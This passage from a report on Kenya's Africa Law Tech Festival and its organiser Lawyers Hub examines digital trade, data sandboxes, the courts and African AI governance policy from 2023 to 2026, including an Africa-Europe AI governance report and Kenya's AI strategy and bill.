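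The case for this borrowing is reasonable because nine African countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, are parties to a separate WTO initiative on e-commerce, and similar rules would spare them from running two systems. Kugler expects the technical help they get under that initiative to make the AfCFTA's obligations easier to meet. The final protocol also did part of what Gillwald wanted by requiring the laws that trust in online trade depends on, though nothing on record connects that requirement to her speech.

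Hanani Hlomani, a research fellow at the same institute, spoke the next morning at Co-Develop's breakfast workshop on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that public and private services run on. He saw distrust as a major barrier, both people's distrust of public institutions and governments' distrust of one another. He added that such infrastructure works only if a large part of the population is online, and that data and devices cost too much for many Africans.

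Hlomani recommended integrated infrastructure across the continent and harmonised policies that would let national systems work together. These would help with the technical barriers, and shared systems might bring down some costs, but they would do less about distrust. Governments that distrust each other will hesitate to connect their identity databases, and citizens who distrust their own government may not want the connection at all. Three months later, Floyd and Musoni (2023) made similar recommendations in *Towards an African digital single market*, calling for common rules and minimum requirements for infrastructure that people could trust. In July 2026 the AfCFTA Secretariat was still calling on states to build this infrastructure.

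### The hackathon

The hackathon had a policy side and a technical side, and asked how AI could help with trade. Teams could work on customs procedures, market information, platforms for buyers and sellers, or monitoring of compliance with AfCFTA rules. The organisers also set four questions:

- What is the AI governance framework for digital trade in Africa?
- What data would an online observatory of African digital trade need?
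- How could AI check the credibility of the material on it?
- How could the observatory capture data in real time, for example by updating its record of Africa's "34 AI regulation acts" automatically?

The last question contains a mistake, because no African country had a dedicated AI law even a year later. The organisers may have meant data protection laws, since Kugler counts 33 of those.

Teams made about ten pitches, including tools for cross-border trade and AI document translators, which were similar to the idea that came second in 2020. The top three could win up to 5,000 US dollars, but Kabando doesn't make clear whether that was each or in total. Kabando doesn't name the winners, and no known account traces a later product, law or observatory to the contest. The Hub also planned a gala dinner with awards in seven categories, including cross-border payments, e-commerce and digital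 public infrastructure, but no list of those winners has turned up either.

### Designing a cross-border sandbox

The Datasphere Initiative's workshop on 12 July left more behind. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which regulators and companies test a new technology or way of using data. A cross-border sandbox involves regulators from at least two countries and can let companies share data between them under agreed conditions. According to Datasphere Initiative's *Africa Forum on Sandboxes for Data Inaugural Workshop* (2023), participants split into groups, and each group designed a sandbox for a data problem that the organisers had assigned. They followed the six steps in *Sandboxes for data*:

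1. Choose partners and an issue. The report advises starting with regulators whose laws are fairly similar, and with one tightly defined question.
2. Agree on goals. Regulators need to settle whether they only want to clarify existing law or are also willing to relax it during the trial. One sample goal is to resolve three cases within 24 months.
3. Identify who takes part. Regulators make the decisions, companies bring the technology, and civil society groups or academics can represent the people whose data is involved.
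4. Settle the format, length and funding. Charging companies would cover some costs but might exclude the startups that a sandbox is supposed to help.
5. Deal with risks. Companies usually know more about their technology than regulators do, and the partners must decide who is liable if data leaks and how to enforce the companies' promises.
6. Decide how to judge the results, such as whether companies could carry out the decisions and whether other regulators could use them.

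For lorry records sent between Kenya and Uganda, the question in step 1 might be whether a route still counts as personal data after the company removes the driver's name. A British sandbox dealt with a similar, narrow question. FutureFlow wanted to use customers' financial data, under pseudonyms, to detect crime. The trial showed that people could be re-identified, and the participants worked out security measures to reduce the risk, which gave both the company and the regulator an answer they could use.

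The Nairobi simulation left out some of the difficulties of running a sandbox, because the organisers had already chosen the issues and participants didn't have to find staff or accept legal liability. Real sandboxes are expensive and handle one narrow problem at a time, which makes them difficult for new data protection authorities with little money to run. They also can't satisfy a government that keeps data within its borders for national security or to give its police easy access. The best precedent for a cross-border sandbox was a pilot that Southeast Asian states and the mobile industry's trade association proposed in 2019, but the Datasphere Initiative could find no results from it. Neither account of the Nairobi workshop describes the groups' designs.

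The workshop was the first held by the Africa Forum on Sandboxes for Data. Datasphere Initiative's *Launch of the Africa Forum on Sandboxes for Data* says that the organisation announced the Forum at the festival, with funding from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and partners including Lawyers Hub and the African Development Bank. But IGF's *Sandboxes to solutions* (2023), a session proposal for the UN's Internet Governance Forum, traces the announcement to that body's meeting in Addis Ababa in late 2022. The idea for the Forum therefore predated its public launch at the festival.

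The Forum later held meetings with regulators and working groups on particular sectors. By 2025 the Datasphere Initiative had mapped 25 national sandboxes in 15 African countries and two regional ones, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025). The regional ones were Ecobank's Pan-African Banking Sandbox and the Digital Earth Africa Analysis Sandbox. Both appear to be places for developers or analysts to work with software and data, rather than joint trials by regulators like those the groups had designed in Nairobi.

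## Education, courts and AI policy, 2024 to 2026

Lawyers Hub returned to AI for the August 2024 festival, with the theme "AI & the Year of Education". The AU had made 2024 its Year of Education. Vellum's *Executive Walkway* (2024), a Kenyan newsletter, announced a three-day summit but gave only two dates, 26 and 27 August. An AI policy summer school was to run on both days at Riara University in Nairobi, with the conference on the 27th. The three-day figure may come from adding the two days of summer school to the one day of conference.

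The organisers aimed to help Africans write AI policy, to get lawyers, officials, innovators and civil society to share what they knew, and to promote responsible AI. None of these aims concerns schools or teaching, so the summer school is the only visible connection to education.

The 2024 festival very probably took place. The Hub's festival page lists it among past editions with the same dates, and publicity for the 2025 festival called it the sixth. But no known account names a speaker, a session or a partner. The Hub's newsletter on AI policy, which first appeared in September 2024, reports on a conference in Lagos but does not mention the Nairobi festival a few weeks earlier.

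### Lenaola's keynote on the courts

The 2025 festival is slightly better documented. The Hub first advertised it for June, but Silicon Africa's *Nairobi to Host This Year's Africa Law Tech Festival* (2025) gives the dates as 15 and 16 July and the venue as the premises of a Jain community organisation on Loresho Ridge Road. The theme was "Disruptions & Adjustments", referring to the effects of new technology and global change on African legal systems. The Hub expected company lawyers, judges, bar leaders, law firms and startups to attend. It also planned workshops, hackathons, another digital rights concert and a gala dinner with awards for digital trade, e-commerce and public infrastructure. The award fields were much the same as in 2023, so some of this may be recycled publicity. No report confirms that the concert, the hackathons or the dinner happened.

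Isaac Lenaola, a Supreme Court judge, gave the keynote on behalf of Chief Justice Martha Koome, according to the Judiciary of Kenya's *Supreme Court Judge Isaac Lenaola speaks at the Africa Law Tech Festival* (2025). Lenaola chairs the judiciary's committee on integrated court management systems. Justices Aleem Visram and Caroline Kendagor also attended.

His title was "Disruptions and Adjustments: The Changing Landscape for the Judiciary in Kenya". He called courts "not only temples of justice, but also nodes in a digital ecosystem" and said the judiciary could not stand outside digital change. He covered four subjects:

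- how technology disrupts the judiciary;
- how it affects people who use the courts;
- what part the judiciary should play in adopting it;
- what it will mean for access to justice.

The judiciary published these headings and the one quotation, but apparently not the speech, so Lenaola's answers are unknown. A modern court does resemble a node, because it exchanges records with police, prosecutors, prisons and law firms. Linking their systems would save people from carrying paper files, but a leak or breakdown in one system would affect the others. The second heading covers the same topic as the 2021 masterclass on online courts, but there is no record of whether Lenaola addressed the problems its teachers had raised.

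Other countries had already made specific decisions of the kind his third heading implies. Lawyers Hub's *Africa AI Policy Monthly Review* (2024), the newsletter mentioned above, describes several. On 29 August 2024, two Egyptian ministries agreed to install AI that transcribes courtroom speech. They planned to use it in all criminal and economic courts, with special applications in 66 courtrooms that handle pretrial detention. The summary presents this as a gain in efficiency and mentions no human check of the transcripts, though a wrong word in the transcript of a detention hearing could keep someone in prison.

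From October 2024, Singapore's Supreme Court allowed people filing documents to use generative AI but made them responsible for checking the output, and it banned AI-fabricated evidence. The Nigerian Bar Association also stressed human oversight in its August 2024 guidelines for lawyers.

### The missing account of 2026

The main evidence of a 2026 edition is a calendar entry by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. The entry, *Africa Tech Law Summit, Nairobi, Kenya*, lists an open event on 9 and 10 August, in person and online. The name is new, but the entry's description of the Africa Law Tech Festival is identical to the one in Lawyers Hub's *Legal Tech Video Library*. Its joining link leads to the Hub's events page, so the Hub was almost certainly the organiser.

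ICANN's entry has no theme, venue or speakers. The times look like placeholders, since the event starts at 16:00 UTC (7 p.m. in Nairobi) on a Sunday and ends at the same time on Monday.

No account of the summit having taken place has turned up. This is only weak evidence that the Hub cancelled it, because no account of the 2024 festival has turned up either. The change of name is also hard to interpret. Kabando reported that the festival's panel discussions in 2023 were called "Africa Law Tech Summits", so the Hub may have planned a shorter event made up of panels. It may instead have renamed the whole festival, or ICANN may have got the name wrong.

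It is unclear how the festival relates to the Africa Law Tech Forum, which Bonyo convenes for policymakers, regulators and bar associations. Her World Economic Forum profile mentions both the forum and the festival, then in its fifth year, which suggests that they were separate activities in about 2024. Her newer profile at Harvard Kennedy School, for a fellowship in 2026 and 2027, mentions only the forum. The Hub could have merged the festival into the forum, but the festival's absence from a short biography is weak evidence of that. No dates or programme for a forum meeting have been found.

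### The claim of 11,000 attendees

Before the 2025 festival, the Hub advertised "11,000+ Attendees" and "75+ Countries" on its page without saying which years the figures covered. It expected about 2,000 people from 40 countries in 2025, so the figures can't describe one ordinary year.

They are more likely to be running totals. The Hub's earlier figures of 1,200 for 2020, 7,500 for 2021 and 2,000 for 2023 add up to 10,700. If the Hub reached 11,000 this way, the unexplained 2021 figure makes up about two thirds of the total, and only about 300 people are left for 2022 and 2024 together, which seems too few. A running total would also count anyone who came every year more than once.

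A total of 11,000 over five editions averages 2,200 a year, close to the "over 2,000 delegates" in the Hub's standard description. But that average would combine one very large online year with several much smaller ones. The World Economic Forum profile gives a higher figure, 2,500 people a year.

The figure of 75 countries is more plausible as a total over several years, since different countries can take part each year. The African Union has 55 members, so at least 20 of the 75 would have to be outside Africa. The Hub has not published a list of the countries.

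### The Africa AI Policy Lab and its index

The Hub's written work from these years is easier to check than its events. Much of it comes from the Africa AI Policy Lab, which Bonyo founded. The Lab existed by August 2024, when the Hub published *5 Years of AI Regulation in Africa* for it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, though the African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Africa Policy Tool* lists the Lab under 2025.

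For that report, Lawyers Hub reviewed material on AI policy published from 2019 to 2024 and compared three regional blocs, in East, southern and West Africa. The report cites a 2021 index of how ready governments were to use AI, in which Mauritius scored 52.71, Egypt 49.75, South Africa 48.24 and the Central African Republic 20.73. A single continental policy would therefore have to work for governments with very different levels of readiness.

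The review of 2021 is poor, however. Although the report is a history of African regulation, most of the review describes Build Back Better, an American spending programme, and the footnotes cite White House documents from 2023. This suggests that nobody edited the report carefully.

The monthly review followed in September 2024. Its first issue includes a "legislative tracker" with six entries:

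| Country | Measure | Status in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Guidelines on AI for lawyers | Released |
| Kenya | Measures against AI-driven disinformation | Announced |
| Namibia | Data protection and cybercrime bills | Nearly complete |
| Zambia | National AI strategy | Due in October |
| Tanzania | AI safety standards | In development |
| Egypt | AI transcripts in courtrooms | Announced |

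Only the Nigerian guidelines were finished, and a bar association wrote those, not a parliament. None of the six was an AI law.

Bonyo's Harvard profile credits the Lab with producing the Africa AI Governance Index, but no published index, method or country scores have been found. Lawyers Hub's *Knowledge Hub*, a catalogue of the organisation's publications, advertises policy maps covering 54 countries and more than 200 policies. An index could draw on those maps, but the catalogue has no category for one. To score countries, the Lab would have to decide whether having a written strategy counts as much as having a staffed regulator.

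The African AI Governance Index Foundation, a Ghanaian organisation whose project has almost the same name, launched its own platform in Accra in February 2026, according to Graphic Online's *New AI governance platform seeks to map Africa's digital future* (2026). The two projects appear to be unrelated.

### The Africa-Europe report of May 2026

On 12 May 2026, the Hub launched its report *Africa–Europe Cooperation on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in Nairobi, at the Africa Forward Summit rather than its own festival. The summit was a meeting between France and African countries. TechTrendsKE lists Clara Chappaz, a French government official, and Bitange Ndemo, a former official in Kenya's ICT ministry, among the keynote speakers. The Hub wrote the report with support from AFD, the French development agency, according to AFD's *Defining an alternative path for AI governance in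 the Global South* (2026). None of the published accounts explains how the Hub gathered its evidence.

The news site iAfrica (2026) gives the fullest account. The Hub mainly argues that African countries have become much better at making rules for technology but have not gained much say over rules made elsewhere. About 45 have data protection laws, and 39 have a working data protection authority, up from fewer than 10 in 2015. Yet the EU wrote its AI Act without African input, and few African experts sit on the international committees that write technical standards for AI.

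The Hub estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act initially costs providers of high-risk systems €193,000 to €330,000, and more than €400,000 with annual maintenance. An African provider that sells only at home would not pay these costs unless its government copied the rules. Those that export to the EU would, and Gichana (2026), in *The AI Scramble*, warns that this could shut African firms out of the European market. She adds that proposed reforms in Europe suggest the EU now finds some of these duties too heavy.

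The Hub also objects to what it calls data colonialism. In farming, finance and health, foreign companies often store and process African data and earn most of the money from it. Gichana connects this to weak regulators, who need technical staff to audit an algorithm or negotiate with a large cloud company.

The Hub proposes five remedies:

1. A regular dialogue on AI between African and European data protection authorities.
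2. A fund of $200 million over five years to strengthen AI governance in Africa.
3. An AU–EU protocol on AI in elections, before the African elections of 2027.
4. African participation in the EU's "adequacy" process, by which it decides whether a country protects personal data well enough to receive it freely from Europe.
5. A joint research consortium under African lead researchers.

The dialogue is the easiest to start, since the authorities already exist and it needs no new law. The fund matters more, though it is more modest than it sounds. Split equally among the 39 authorities, it would give each about $1 million a year, and the accounts of the report name no donor. It could still help with standards, because national standards bodies can join the international committees if they can pay for experts to attend. The adequacy proposal is the least likely to succeed, because the EU would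 have to give outsiders a role in applying its law.

AFD's support is a reason for some caution, because the report recommends closer cooperation with Europe and, according to AFD's summary, more support from development finance institutions, of which AFD is one. But the Hub also criticises the AI Act's costs and the way the EU wrote it, so it did not simply repeat its funder's views.

The economic forecasts in iAfrica's article need more caution. One is that AI could add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030 and create 500,000 jobs a year. Another, from a development bank initiative, is for about $1 trillion and up to 40 million jobs by 2035. The second forecast has a much smaller economic gain but far more jobs, and the article does not explain why, though the two may measure different things.

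The Hub's point about implementation is better supported. Zimbabwe's 2026 AI strategy proposes several new bodies, none of which was operating when the report came out. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after readers found AI-generated references in it. AFD organised a meeting in Nairobi in March 2026 with the OECD and the British and Kenyan governments, where participants also complained of weak institutions and shortages of skills and computing power.

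No source traces the report to the festival. AFD hosted the Paris meeting on the same subject in 2022, but nobody has described the report as a continuation of the roadmap planned for that meeting.

### Kenya's AI strategy and bill

In March 2025, Kenya launched a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. It favours local talent, data in African languages and infrastructure under Kenyan control. The government estimated the cost at 152 billion shillings, over a billion US dollars, but the 2026/27 budget has no dedicated money for it, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026). Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, would sort AI systems by risk, much as the EU does, and create an AI commissioner. An advisory committee would include companies, scientists and civil society, according to Ngugi's *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government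 Sees It* (2026). In August 2026 the bill was still a proposal, and the ICT ministry was drafting a separate policy. The Hub's Africa-Europe report warns that the commissioner will have little credibility without proper funding from the first day. There is no documented link between the festival and either the strategy or the bill.

### Bonyo's AU and UN roles

Bonyo has closer ties to the African Union than the festival does. She contributed to the technical committee for the AU's data policy framework and serves on its AI working group, according to her Harvard profile. In July 2024, a month before the festival, the AU's Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy, which encourages member states to adopt national strategies and build skills, data and computing power. There is no record of whether Bonyo contributed to the strategy.

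These are personal appointments and don't amount to AU backing for the festival. No known programme or report names an AU official as a speaker at any edition, and no list of partners includes the AU. The 2024 theme referred to the AU's Year of Education, but any organiser could have made that reference.

Her UN roles are also independent of the festival, though some of her contacts overlap with it. She joined a UN working group on data governance in 2025 and co-chaired the human rights cluster at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. In 2024 she served on a UN initiative on safeguards for digital public infrastructure. The office of Amandeep Singh Gill, the festival's 2023 keynote speaker, helped run that initiative. She has also consulted for GIZ, the German development agency, which taught a masterclass at the 2023 festival.
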